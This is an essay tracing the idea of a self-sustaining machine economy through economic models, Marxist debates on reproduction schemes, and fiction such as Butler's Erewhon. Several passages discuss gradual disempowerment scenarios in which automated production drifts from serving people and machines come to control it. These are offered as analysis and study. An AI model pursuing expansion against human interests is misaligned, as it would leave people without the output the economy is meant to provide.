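# The self-sustaining machine economy: where the scenario came from and how its versions differ

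## What a self-sustaining machine economy would be

A self-sustaining machine economy is an economy of automated producers that maintains and expands itself without human workers and, in its full form, without human owners or buyers. Its mines, foundries, power stations and software firms would sell mainly to one another and spend their earnings on expansion. No such economy exists, but the idea has a long history. Recent versions include the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" and the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web". Most writers who describe such an economy treat it as a bad outcome in which output rises year after year while people get less and less of it.

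*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose their influence over society, describes today's economy, by contrast, as mainly a system of humans producing for other humans. In its example, a person in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because she has money, mostly from being paid for her work. If machines do the work, her money has to come from somewhere else.

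### From iron ore to a car

Most products reach people at the end of a chain of sales. Macmillan's *Calculating GDP*, a page from an economics textbook, uses a car as an example. A mining company sells iron ore to a steel company for $4,200, the steel company sells steel to a carmaker for $9,000, and the carmaker sells the finished car to a household for $21,500. These sales total $34,700, but they add only $21,500 to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a year. The price of the car already includes the price of the steel, which includes the price of the ore.

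The household's purchase of the car is final demand. The purchases of ore and steel are intermediate demand, meaning purchases of goods and services that producers use up in making others. All $13,200 of intermediate demand in this chain depends on the sale of the car, because if households stop buying cars, the carmaker stops ordering steel and the steel company stops ordering ore.

If the chain is automated, driverless trucks haul the ore, software runs the furnace, and robots assemble the car. The firms have no employees left, but a household still buys the car. If the third firm then builds haul trucks for the mine instead of family cars, ore becomes steel, steel becomes trucks, and the trucks haul more ore. That is the core of a closed production loop, a set of producers that supply one another with all the inputs they need. A real loop would take far more than three firms, because trucks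 also need tyres, chips and fuel, and the loop is incomplete until the makers of those things join. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes how such loops could form without anyone planning them. Automated companies could cluster together because they can deal with each other at machine speed, and some clusters could end up trading only among themselves.

The change could easily go unnoticed in headline statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts personal consumption, capital investment, government purchases and exports as final demand. Equipment that a firm keeps and uses is capital investment, so the haul truck counts as final demand just as the family car did. Pearson's *Measuring National Income and Output GDP Concepts*, a set of study notes, makes the same distinction for a bakery, where the flour is an intermediate product and the oven a final one.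 An economy that built nothing except machines for building machines could therefore have a large and growing GDP. A narrower definition of final demand is more useful for judging whether production serves anybody. It includes only purchases of things wanted for their own sake, above all household consumption. Under this definition, buying the oven or the truck is reinvestment, which means spending income on more productive capacity instead of consumption.

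Heavy trade between firms doesn't show that an economy is a closed loop either, because the supply chains may still end with human consumers. The Bureau sorts industries into four stages of production and puts grain farming in the first, the furthest from the consumer, but the grain still becomes bread that people eat. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US economic activity (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy expanded at sluggish 1.5% pace in second quarter*).

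### Owners, competition and proxies

In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek gives the textbook division of an economy's output into investment (such as new trucks), government spending and consumption. For a given output, more reinvestment leaves less for people to consume now and usually raises output later.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when machines could cover this bill out of their own earnings. Their model has physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which is AI capacity that does the work of a person but which investors can build, own and expand like any other equipment. Workers, capital owners and the owners of artificial labour each save part of their income, and those savings pay for further automation. Early on, the savings of workers may be part of what keeps the process going.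 Automation can then undercut itself, since it may shrink the wages that help to finance it. "Breakaway" is the point at which it no longer needs them:

$$s_K R_K + s_\Lambda R_\Lambda \ge I$$

Here $R_K$ and $R_\Lambda$ are the incomes from capital and from artificial labour, $s_K$ and $s_\Lambda$ are the shares of those incomes that their owners save, and $I$ is the investment needed to maintain and extend automation. A further step of automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers total output, provided it moves enough income from wages to machine owners. Wages may rise or fall as artificial labour accumulates, depending on how easily that labour substitutes for people. So an economy can become financially self-sustaining while people still earn wages, and in this model people still own all the machines.

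Ownership can be hard to trace in practice. A holding company may own a carmaker, an investment fund may own the holding company, and the fund may belong to a pension scheme for retired teachers. The teachers are then the ultimate owners, meaning the people at the end of the chain who have a right to the profits. If the chain ran in a circle, or stopped at a computer program from which no person could claim money, the carmaker would have no human ultimate owner.

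Competition determines which firms survive. A steel company that charges more than its rivals for the same steel loses its customers, and one that earns less has trouble raising money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses this to explain why voluntary restraint fails. A firm that slows its own automation loses its market position, and if a country holds automated firms back, other countries offer them tax incentives, because these firms bring in revenue and need no schools or hospitals. Which goods competition favours depends on who is buying, so a carmaker that sells to households needs cars that people like to drive, while a truck maker that sells to mines needs trucks that haul cheaply.

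Profit is supposed to connect the machine economy to what people want. It is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what they want, as is reported satisfaction. Alignment is the degree to which a system, whether an AI, a firm or a whole economy, does what people want. A system that pursues a proxy can drift away from what the proxy stands for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this problem to writing contracts. Just as no employer can write a contract that covers every eventuality, no designer can write a goal for an AI system that does, so the designer cannot be sure what the system is optimizing.

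*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) treats an economy that responds to consumers' purchases as having a form of alignment with human value. The paper concedes that purchases are a flawed measure, because a rich person can spend more on a whim than a poor person can on a need, and suggests that market prices would reflect human value better if every consumer had the same basic income. Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI systems do the shopping and misjudge their users' wishes in the same direction, prices stop reflecting how much people want one thing relative to another, and producers follow those prices.

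### Three grades

Writers on machine economies often have different things in mind, and a good deal of the disagreement goes away when one separates three grades:

- (a) Automated production for human owners and buyers. Machines do the work, people collect the profits, and people buy the products.
- (b) Production mostly for other firms. People still own the firms, but most output goes to other firms, and reinvestment crowds out consumption.
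- (c) Production with neither human owners nor human buyers.

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* is about grade (a), in which nobody works in production but consumers still direct it. Grade (a) might be very pleasant, or it might be grim if a few families owned the machines and everyone else had neither wages nor profits. The grim outcome would be a failure of distribution among people, which is a different problem from an economy that no longer serves people.

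### Why automation alone does not get there

Automation removes the workers but does not by itself remove the owners or the buyers. When a robot replaces a welder, the welder's former wage goes to the robot's owner or, through lower prices, to customers, and these people can spend it as they like. To get from (a) to (c), human purchases have to fall to zero and humans have to lose the right to the profits, and each of these changes needs its own cause.

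Poverty is the most obvious way human demand could fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that if AI labour replaces human labour, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers. Many people would then buy less, but the money would go to owners of capital, who also spend on food, travel and houses. They might choose to reinvest nearly all of it, but they could later decide to spend more.

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, found a less obvious route. In their model, machines use electricity to produce consumer goods or more machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and they can unplug any machine. The software in each machine determines only how many copies of itself the machine builds before it switches to making consumer goods. The efficient machine builds exactly one copy to replace itself.

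Suppose a copying error produces a machine that builds slightly more successors. As an invented example, say every machine makes three units in total. The efficient machine makes one successor and two units of consumer goods, while the faulty one makes 1.1 successors and 1.9 units of goods. If both kinds keep receiving the same electricity, then after fifty generations the efficient machine has one descendant and the faulty one has about 117.

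Whether the fault spreads depends on what buyers can see. If they can read the software perfectly, faulty machines can sell at a lower price, so firms have less reason to produce them and give them less electricity, and they die out. Markets can then keep the economy working for people, as in the textbooks. If buyers see only a noisy signal of each machine's performance, however precise, a small enough fault still spreads, because the price penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying as the fault gets smaller. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome of this case, machines make only machines and human consumption is zero. In the version where buyers can tell nothing about the software, the prices of machines and electricity also fall to zero in that outcome, so people own everything but earn nothing from it.

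That is the extreme case of grade (b), and it happens even though humans still own the machines and can switch them off. The theorem depends on its assumptions, including that nobody can rewrite a machine's software, and the proof doesn't establish when the collapse would happen. *The Selfish Machine*, an article by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, gives a reason for doubt by arguing that people with foresight decide which AI systems to keep and can select for docility, much as breeders do, even in a ruthless market. The article grants that systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. But breeders select on traits they can see, and Ely and Szentes are concerned with faults too slight to notice. The better reply is probably that these faults would add up to a noticeable problem. Shops would run short long before consumption reached zero, and people who could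 recall and reprogram the machines would have time to do it.

None of this changes who owns the machines. Grade (c) would require either that software own property in its own right or that chains of ownership no longer end with a human. Whether either could happen depends on law and engineering, which these models do not cover.

### Three questions for every version

Ownership of the machines separates grade (b) from grade (c) and also shows who could call a halt. An owner who receives the profits but cannot understand what the firm does has less power than the word "owner" suggests.

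Versions of the scenario differ in what competition selects for. In some, firms compete on cost, and in others they compete on a proxy such as reported satisfaction. In Ely and Szentes's model, the trait that spreads is the tendency to make copies. What competition selects for also depends on whether people still do the selecting.

Economists disagree about whether production needs human demand. Korinek says an economy could run without it, "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines". *Robots Are Us* (2017) presents a model in which, under certain conditions, smart machines undermine their own customer base and more supply leads over time to less demand. In *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024), Barkan models an economy where one firm is both the only seller of goods and the only employer, and also finds that a gain in productivity need not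 bring growth.

These results are compatible because an economy built around selling to households can run down when households lose their wages, while one that had already turned to making trucks for mines might carry on. Somebody or something would still have to keep deciding to invest. Human investors normally do so to have more to spend later, but a program with a standing instruction to expand would not need that reason. Manzotti (2022), in *I Shop Therefore I Am*, asks whether AI could also replace people as consumers, in which case final demand could come from AI.

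### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody can observe a self-sustaining machine economy, so the literature relies on substitutes for observation. Theory, from Marx to present-day growth models, shows what follows from stated assumptions. Barkan defends such models as a way to explore changes for which no data exist. However, their results can be very sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. In Ely and Szentes's model, the stable outcome changes from the best to the worst when the software goes from perfectly to almost perfectly transparent.

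Novels can show what daily life in such an economy might be like, and novelists often noticed a possibility before economists did, but the author chooses the ending, so it isn't evidence of what is likely to happen. Thought experiments simplify a case to test one inference. The best known in this field is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's AI system that turns all the world's productive resources to making paperclips, which is an argument about what a badly chosen goal permits, not a prediction. Events can contradict a forecast, at least when it comes with dates or conditions. Working software is the only one of these that anyone can test directly. A program that earns money and pays its own server bill proves that software can do so under present law and with present payment systems, but it doesn't prove that thousands of such programs could supply one another with chips and electricity.

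## Marx and his successors on production for its own sake

Economists were arguing about machines that make machines more than a century ago, with coal mines and steam engines in mind. The argument began with the work of Karl Marx (1818–1883), who thought that a capitalist economy produces for profit and meets people's needs only when doing so is profitable. His readers disagreed about how far production could become independent of those needs. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky took the idea as far as an economy with only one worker left.

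### Money that becomes more money

Marx distinguished two reasons for trading. A weaver sells linen to buy food. Marx wrote this sequence as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and it ends when the weaver eats. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 follows the sequence M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus a gain, here £10. The merchant wants the cotton only to sell it, and can spend the £110 on more cotton. In *The General Formula for Capital*, a chapter of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx (1867) concludes that this movement has no natural end, because £110 is still a limited sum and the merchant has the same reason to increase it as before.

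A manufacturer's money takes a longer route. *Capital Volume II*, which Friedrich Engels edited from Marx's manuscripts after his death, gives it as

$$M - C \cdots P \cdots C' - M'$$

The manufacturer buys materials, machines and people's working time (M–C), uses them in production (P), and sells a product worth more than these inputs (C′–M′). Marx attributed the extra value to labour. He measured the value of goods by the labour time normally needed to make them. If workers produce the equivalent of their wages in five hours but work a ten-hour day, the employer keeps the product of the other five hours. Marx called this surplus value.

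Someone who looked only at the accounts would see a sum of value turn from money into cotton, then yarn, then a larger sum of money, over and over. In Ben Fowkes's English translation, Marx writes that value in this movement becomes an "automatic subject" (an older translation has "automatically active character").

He meant part of this literally. A firm that runs its money through the circuit never reaches a point where it has enough, and an owner who stops reinvesting falls behind rivals who continue. The circuit therefore runs in much the same way whatever the owner's private tastes. Marx called the capitalist "capital personified" because he was interested in what anyone in that position has to do.

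Marx is speaking figuratively when he describes value as doing this by itself. When he writes in the same passage that value lays golden eggs, he is joking about how the process looks to someone who watches only the money. In his own explanation, workers produce the increase and capitalists, who have "consciousness and a will", decide to reinvest it. The philosopher Nick Land later dropped that qualification and described capital as an intelligence in its own right. Marx's circuit needs people as both workers and capitalists, so it is some way from a self-sustaining machine economy, but it already has the most important feature of one, a rule for expansion that is not based on anyone's needs.

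### The two departments

A single firm doesn't care whether it makes bread or ploughs, provided they sell. For an economy as a whole it matters a great deal, because somebody has to make the things that wear out. *Capital Volume II* therefore asks how the yearly product of a whole society replaces what the society used up in making it. Marx divided production into two departments. Department I makes means of production, such as machines and materials, and Department II makes consumer goods. He split the value of each department's product into constant capital ($c$), which is the value of the machines and materials used up, variable capital ($v$), which is wages, and surplus value ($s$). His figures were:

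$$\text{I: } 4000c + 1000v + 1000s = 6000$$
$$\text{II: } 2000c + 500v + 500s = 3000$$

In simple reproduction, the capitalists consume their whole surplus and the economy neither grows nor shrinks. Department I produces means of production worth 6,000. It buys 4,000 of this itself, and Department II buys the other 2,000. Department II produces consumer goods worth 3,000. Its own workers and capitalists buy 1,000, and those of Department I buy the other 2,000. The new value that people's work has added during the year, wages and surplus together, is also 3,000. *Understanding Capital Volume II* (Fox 1985) quotes Marx's explanation that the two are equal because people in this case consume all the value they have newly produced.

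What the two departments sell each other has to balance. Department I's workers and capitalists want consumer goods worth $v + s$, and Department II wants means of production worth its $c$. The condition is

$$I(v+s) = IIc$$

or 2,000 = 2,000. Suppose Department I were a quarter larger, at 5000c + 1250v + 1250s, with Department II unchanged. Means of production worth 500 would then find no buyer, while people looked in vain for another 500 of consumer goods.

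The remaining 4,000 of Department I's product, two-thirds of the total, stays in the department to replace its own machines and materials. The machine works uses iron from the mine, for example, and the mine uses machines from the works. Marx's economy therefore already contains a large loop of machine-making, but the loop isn't closed, because Department I's workers and owners need food, which the department doesn't produce.

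Marx changed the proportions to model a growing economy. Department I stays at 6,000, and Department II shrinks to 1500c + 376v + 376s = 2,252. The two departments now use up only 5,500 of means of production a year, while Department I makes 6,000, which leaves 500 for expansion. The total product is 8,252, less than the 9,000 of the stationary economy. Marx chose a smaller total to show that growth depends on how an economy divides its production, not on how much it produces.

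Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, put this into algebra. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, divided the surplus of each department into a part $\alpha$ that the capitalists consume and a part $\beta$ that they reinvest, and divided $\beta$ again into spending on extra means of production ($\beta_c$) and on extra wages ($\beta_v$). If all means of production are to sell, the supply, $c_1 + v_1 + \alpha_1 + \beta_{1c} + \beta_{1v}$, must equal the purchases of both departments, $c_1 + \beta_{1c} + c_2 + \beta_{2c}$. After cancelling, this leaves

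$$v_1 + \alpha_1 + \beta_{1v} = c_2 + \beta_{2c}$$

The equation also gives an exact condition for a closed production loop. The three terms on the left are what people in Department I spend on consumer goods. If machines do all the work there and the owners reinvest all their profit, all three terms are zero. The right-hand side must then be zero too, so Department II buys no machines from Department I. The two departments no longer trade, and Department I can keep growing by itself.

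### Tugan-Baranovsky's one worker

Marx himself did not draw that conclusion, and it was Tugan-Baranovsky who came close to it. Tugan-Baranovsky (1901), in *Studien zur Theorie und Geschichte der Handelskrisen in England*, a history of English commercial crises, asked what happens when capitalists cut their own consumption and reinvest the difference. Common sense suggests that goods pile up unsold. He used three departments, separating the consumer goods of workers from those of capitalists, and compared an economy without reinvestment with one whose capitalists reinvest half their profits:

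| Value of product | No reinvestment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production | 1,440 | 1,680 | 1,960 | 2,286⅔ |
| Workers' consumer goods | 720 | 840 | 980 | 1,143⅓ |
| Capitalists' consumer goods | 720 | 360 | 420 | 490 |
| Total | 2,880 | 2,880 | 3,360 | 3,920 |

All the output of year 1 is sold. The capitalists make a profit of 720 and spend half of it on the 360 of goods made for them. The expanded production of year 2 absorbs the rest of the output, using 1,680 of means of production and paying wages of 840. If every branch had expanded evenly, luxury goods would have gone unsold and too few machines would have been available, so the composition of output has to change along with the spending. Tugan-Baranovsky acknowledged that this is difficult and attributed periodic crises to the failure to get the proportions right.

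Total demand for goods rises from 2,880 in the first column to 3,360 in year 2, while demand for consumer goods falls from 1,440 to 1,400. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that demand in a capitalist economy is "in a certain sense" independent of how much society consumes.

The socialist theorist Karl Kautsky noticed that in Tugan-Baranovsky's example, consumption falls while output rises only at the moment when the economy starts to reinvest. By year 3 consumption is 1,633⅓, well above where it began, and from then on it grows by a sixth every year along with everything else. For consumption to keep falling while output rises, something else has to change, and for Tugan-Baranovsky that was mechanization. In a later work on industrial crises, which Bukharin quotes at length, he imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one. This worker runs all the machinery and uses it to make new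 machines, as well as consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists choose to consume less, the economy makes still more machines, and coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron every year until the deposits run out.

Tugan-Baranovsky thought such a scheme simple to construct, and it is. Suppose that every 100 spent on means of production and wages yields a product worth 150, that each worker earns 1 a year, and that the capitalists consume 10 a year and reinvest the rest. The workforce shrinks from forty to one:

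| Year | Means of production used | Wages | Total product | New means of production | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 20 | 210 | 190 | 20 |
| 3 | 190 | 10 | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 4 | 285 | 5 | 435 | 424 | 11 |
| 5 | 424 | 1 | 637.5 | 626.5 | 11 |

Each year's consumer goods equal the capitalists' 10 plus the next year's wages, and the next year's production uses all the new means of production, so nothing is left unsold in any year. (In year 5 the one worker stays on.) Output has more than quadrupled and consumption has fallen by almost two-thirds, which puts this economy far into grade (b), production mostly for other firms.

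### Who is it for?

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the Polish-German revolutionary and economist Rosa Luxemburg mocked Tugan-Baranovsky for treating sums that come out even as proof that real economies behave in the same way. She remarked that accumulation of the kind he described can go on for ever, or at least until the ink and paper run out. In her next chapter, *The End of Russian Legalist Marxism*, she wrote that he had mistaken Marx's diagram for the solution when it only formulated the problem.

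Rosa Luxemburg asked which new consumers production keeps growing to serve. They can't be the capitalists, she argued, because the capitalists are saving. More workers buy more bread, but capitalists don't enlarge their factories in order to feed more workers. She thought it circular to answer that coal is produced for iron, iron for machines, and machines for more coal. She concluded that capitalism can grow only by selling to buyers outside itself, such as peasants and colonies, and that it would break down once it had absorbed them all.

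Luxemburg also accepted Tugan-Baranovsky's only evidence from real economies, that mining and machine-building were growing faster than industries making things for consumers, but denied that it supported his conclusion. She quoted Kautsky's example of a shirt. A peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen, whereas by Kautsky's time hundreds of enterprises contributed to one shirt, including the makers of the rails and locomotives that carried the cotton to port. Most of these enterprises sell only to other enterprises, yet the whole chain exists to make shirts. She expected a socialist economy to shift even further towards machines. Suppose a machine takes 60 hours to build and saves 100 hours of work, for which the workers receive wages worth 50 hours. A capitalist keeps the workers because their wages are worth less than the machine, while socialist planners would build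 the machine because it saves more work than it takes to build.

Bukharin disagreed with Luxemburg about nearly everything else in this dispute, but he also thought Tugan-Baranovsky was wrong. He argued that machines are ultimately used to make consumer goods, such as cloth or beer. An economy that keeps adding machines will eventually produce far more of these goods, and it will crash if people can't buy them. He also argued that supplying the extra fuel and lubricating oil for the machines would require more workers, who would need consumer goods. This was a fair objection in 1925, but it would not apply if mines and refineries were automated.

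Bukharin's main argument was a dilemma. Either coal and iron go partly into looms and breweries, in which case production depends on consumers after all, or they go only into producing more coal and iron. He thought the second case absurd, and wrote that such production would have no more economic importance than if the one remaining worker spent all day spitting at the ceiling. But he also worked out how it would behave, and found that a general glut could not occur, because too much iron in a closed circle means too little coal.

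Bukharin argued that a closed production loop would be pointless for people, but he conceded that it would be immune to the kind of crisis Marxists expected to bring capitalism down. This matters for the self-sustaining machine economy because it suggests that such production could continue as long as someone, or something, kept ordering it.

Much of the quarrel comes down to Tugan-Baranovsky's assumption that capitalists invest whatever they don't consume. He ruled out hoarding before working out his scheme for a growing economy, and he treated money only as a means of exchange. Given that assumption, and machines that yield a surplus, his arithmetic is correct, and proportions exist in which every product sells while consumption falls. Luxemburg asked who would buy the products, and in the scheme the buyers are next year's producers. But her objection stands on why owners keep investing,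 which the scheme assumes and can't explain.

In a barter economy, Tugan-Baranovsky wrote, a farmer who wanted nothing more but still grew extra grain to exchange would belong in an asylum. He suggested that capitalists do something similar every year because competition compels them to reinvest part of their profits.

Michał Kalecki, a Polish economist who worked out much of Keynes's theory of demand independently, found the weak point in Luxemburg's version (*Collected Works*, 1991). He objected that she wrote as if the capitalist class decided on investment as a whole and held back when it saw that there was no final market. But capitalists make these decisions separately. A steelmaker who expects orders from a truck maker will build a furnace without asking what the trucks are ultimately for.

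Even so, Kalecki valued her scepticism, because orders of this kind can stop. If the truck maker expects a bad year, it cancels its orders, and the steelmaker's furnace stands idle. In a 1951 letter to the economist Joan Robinson, he said he could easily imagine a capitalist economy that stood still or shrank for lack of innovations, without any outside shock. He thought that where capitalism did grow without outside markets, it grew because technical progress kept giving firms new reasons to invest, though not necessarily enough to keep their equipment busy. An economy like the one in the second table could therefore be possible in theory and still stall in its second year. It would be less likely to stall if its investors followed a fixed rule to expand, regardless of expected sales, but no one in this debate considered such investors.

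### What machines add to value

Marx's theory of value posed a further obstacle to the one-worker economy, at least for orthodox Marxists. In this theory, only living labour creates new value, while a machine passes on its own value to what it makes. A loom that took 1,000 hours to build and lasts ten years adds 100 hours of value to each year's cloth, however much cloth it weaves. Surplus value comes entirely from workers, so an economy without workers would produce no surplus value.

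The second table is based on the opposite assumption, that each 100 spent brings in 150 whether it goes on machines or wages. The same five years can be recalculated on Marx's assumptions by keeping the surplus at 1.25 for every 1 of wages, as in year 1, when wages were 40 and the surplus was 50. With the same shrinking workforce and the capitalists still consuming 10 a year, the surplus drops to 25 in year 2, then to 12.5, 6.25 and 1.25. The rate of profit, which is the surplus divided by the capitalists' spending on machines and wages, falls from 50% to about 18%, 8%, 4% and 0.8%. From year 4 the surplus no longer covers the capitalists' consumption.

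Capitalists take part in this because the first to automate gains an advantage. Other firms still need more labour to make the same cloth, and the market price reflects their costs, so a mill with better looms can undercut them slightly and still earn more than they do. The advantage disappears once they have all bought the same looms. Although each firm has acted sensibly, together they have reduced the source of their profits. Marx regarded this as a long-run tendency of capitalism, with various forces working against it.

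Marx had considered something close to full automation ten years before *Capital*, in notebooks from 1857–58 that were published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. The relevant pages, known as the "Fragment on Machines", describe a system of machinery as an automaton that moves itself, with workers as its "conscious linkages". As the system develops, the worker steps aside from production and becomes its watchman and regulator, and the wealth of society comes to depend more on the state of science and its application than on hours worked. Marx saw a contradiction in capital reducing labour time to a minimum while still using it as the measure of wealth. He expected production for exchange to break down as a result, ending capitalism and leaving people with free time to develop themselves.

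His conclusion depends on measuring profit in labour time, as in the example above. A fully automated group of mines and factories might start the year with ten trucks, wear them out, and end it with eleven. The surplus is one truck, whatever its value in hours of labour. An owner can sell it, or send it to the mine and have more trucks the year after. Marx's theory implies that such an economy would produce no surplus value and, by his definition, would no longer be capitalist, but the machines could still produce a surplus of goods.

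Tugan-Baranovsky made this reply himself, in a footnote to his first scheme. He saw no difference between human labour power and "dead" means of labour in creating a surplus product, and thought the machine could be called variable capital as justifiably as the worker. This is why he could reduce the economy to one worker without profits collapsing. *Tugan-Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) reappraises him as a neglected pioneer. It discusses his rejection of the labour theory of value alongside his rejection of both of Marx's accounts of how capitalism would collapse, one from falling profits and the other from stagnation. These rejections fit together well, since automation need not destroy profit if machines can yield a surplus, and growth can continue despite poor consumers if machine makers can buy from one another.

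Bukharin, however, pointed out an inconsistency in Tugan-Baranovsky's position. Tugan-Baranovsky also accepted the theory that means of production get their value from the usefulness of the consumer goods they ultimately help make. On that theory, coal is unfinished linen or bread, so coal that only ever produces more coal should be worth nothing. He needed a different account of price, and one is available. If a tonne of iron takes three tonnes of coal to make, and coal-mining in turn uses up iron, the firms in the loop can exchange the two at rates that let each replace what it used and share the surplus, even if no consumer wants either. A firm could use such prices to find the cheapest way to expand, but they would not reflect what anyone likes.

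### Could an AI be a worker?

*Inhuman Power* (2019), a Marxist study by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, treats the AI of its day as machinery, and so as part of constant capital. The book argues that this AI may become one of the general conditions of production, the infrastructure that every firm relies on, as railways and electricity did. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the whole range of things people can do, is a harder case. Marx distinguished human labour from the work of animals and machines by its purpose and flexibility. His example was an architect, who, unlike a bee, has the building in mind before putting it up. *Inhuman Power* argues that if a machine had these capacities too, Marxists would have no good reason to deny that it could labour and create value.

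If they are right, the machine's "wage" would be the cost of its upkeep, mostly electricity and computing hardware, and its surplus value would be whatever it produced beyond that. Profits would not fall as they do in the five-year example, because new machine workers would replace the human ones. Capitalism could in principle continue without human beings. The authors think present trends make this a real danger and that only a communist revolution would avert it. They criticize writers on the left who welcome automation as a way out of capitalism.

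But in Marx's theory, labouring well is not enough to make someone a wage worker. A worker owns her capacity to work and sells it by the hour, which is how she differs from a slave or an ox. A firm that owns its AI systems has bought them as it buys trucks, so by the usual Marxist accounting they are constant capital, however clever they are. To count as a wage worker, an AI would have to be able to own something and make contracts. Whether AI creates value therefore depends partly on the law, which is odd if value is supposed to explain how the economy moves. The classification may not matter much in practice, because an extra truck produced during the year exists, and somebody decides what to do with it, whether or not it counts as surplus value.

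More recent Marxist work often uses capitalism to explain what people say about AI. In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer argue that fears about AI reveal more about capitalism today than about the technology of the future. Their argument has some force because a system that pursues a numerical goal without limit and can't be talked out of it does resemble Marx's M–C–M′. But this resemblance doesn't show whether such a system could operate without the people who now carry out its decisions.

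### Owners, rivals and buyers in the Marxist picture

In nearly all of these writers' accounts, people own the machines. Even Tugan-Baranovsky's most extreme case, which removes the working class, stays in grade (b) because it keeps the capitalists, who can raise their consumption again whenever they like. Marx's remark that the capitalist is only capital personified suggests that the owner might be replaceable, but Marx never described an economy that had replaced the owner.

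Competition forces owners to reinvest in Tugan-Baranovsky's scheme and to automate in Marx's. This goes against their common interest in both of Marx's senses, since they give up consumption and erode their profits. Kalecki and Tadeusz Kowalik, in a 1971 essay, recall a system without competition, the "general cartel" of the Austrian-German Marxist Rudolf Hilferding. This single organization would run all production according to a plan, and prices would survive only as a formal device for sharing out the product. Hilferding believed that such a cartel could end economic crises but would still fall, because it would drive the conflict of interests between classes to an extreme. A cartel without workers would have no strikes to fear. Without rivals, its owners could choose whether to consume everything or continue production for its own sake by building machines for ever.

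The tradition never reached agreement on human demand. Governments can take the place of the missing household buyers. Luxemburg already counted government purchases, especially of arms, among her outside markets, and Kalecki thought such purchases had become even more important since her day. In his view, arms purchases did much to keep the capitalist economies of his time running, provided the state paid for them by borrowing or by taxing capitalists and not by taxing workers, who would then have bought less. Tanks neither feed people nor produce other goods, but their production can continue as long as an institution has money and a reason to order more.

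## Machine economies in fiction from Butler to Stross

Marx's successors could show that production might continue without consumers, but they had trouble explaining why anyone would keep ordering it. Four works of fiction offer reasons. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people keep improving their machines because they depend on them. In Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" (1954), a government refuses to let the factories shrink. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), factories follow a wartime instruction that nobody can withdraw. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), companies own one another and trade on their own account.

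### Butler's machines and the people who breed them

*Erewhon* is a satire about a traveller who finds a remote country whose people have banned machinery. "The Book of the Machines", which takes up three chapters, is the treatise that persuaded them, written centuries earlier by a local professor. Butler recalled in a later preface that this was the oldest part of the novel. The treatise grew out of his article "Darwin among the Machines". He wrote the article in the back country of New Zealand, and *The Press* in Christchurch printed it on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius.

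Butler's professor argues that machines already reproduce, even if people make them do it. Red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, he says, and nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He also considers the objection that machines don't produce their own kind, since no thimble ever made a thimble. He answers that a complicated machine is less like one animal than like a city, in which each part comes from its own line of specialized producers. This is close to the idea of a closed production loop, in which no single machine has to copy itself as long as the whole set of machines can replace its members. In Butler's version, people supply the one missing input.

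In the treatise, animals improve by struggling with one another, but machines can't struggle, so people compete on their behalf. A mill owner who keeps an old loom when his neighbour buys a better one loses his trade, and anyone else who fails to encourage good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind in the same way. People therefore choose every improvement. *The Selfish Machine* presents much the same fact as reassuring, because breeders can select for docility. Butler's professor draws the opposite conclusion, because buyers choose only the next loom and so have no control over where the series leads.

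The professor also argues that people come to depend on machines gradually. Each machine is a convenience when it arrives, but people then arrange their lives around it, and giving it up becomes painful. He thinks humanity would die out in six weeks if it lost all its machines at once, including knives and clothing, along with its knowledge of mechanics. He notes that miners, stokers and coal merchants spend their lives feeding engines, and asks whether more people might already be tending machines than tending other people. He expects no war between humans and machines, because the change is so gradual that it never offends people's sense of what they are due.

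The professor isn't sure that people would suffer. They might live rather well, as horses and dogs do under human care. But he expects the machines to treat people kindly because the machines would still need people in order to exist. In a self-sustaining machine economy they wouldn't, so his best reason for optimism doesn't apply there.

The Erewhonians took his advice and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. Another Erewhonian writer had argued against the professor that machines are extra limbs. A spade lengthens the arm, and a rich man who can order a train or a steamship has a larger body than a poor man. This writer proposed ranking people by the horsepower they can command. In his account human owners control the machines, and the problem is inequality among people, which belongs to grade (a).

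Butler did not offer the treatise as a forecast. In the preface to his second edition, he denied reviewers' claims that it mocked Darwin and described the chapters as an example of the specious misuse of analogy. The clover analogy does have this weakness, because a likeness between two kinds of reproduction can't establish that machines have interests of their own. The argument about convenience is stronger because it requires only that people compete and would lose by giving up their machines.

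Later writers on AI took Butler more seriously than he may have intended. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*. *The Book of Machines chapter 8*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, reprints long passages from Butler and recommends them. The post calls it incredible that such discussions were in print less than fifteen years after *On the Origin of Species*.

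### Pohl and the duty to consume

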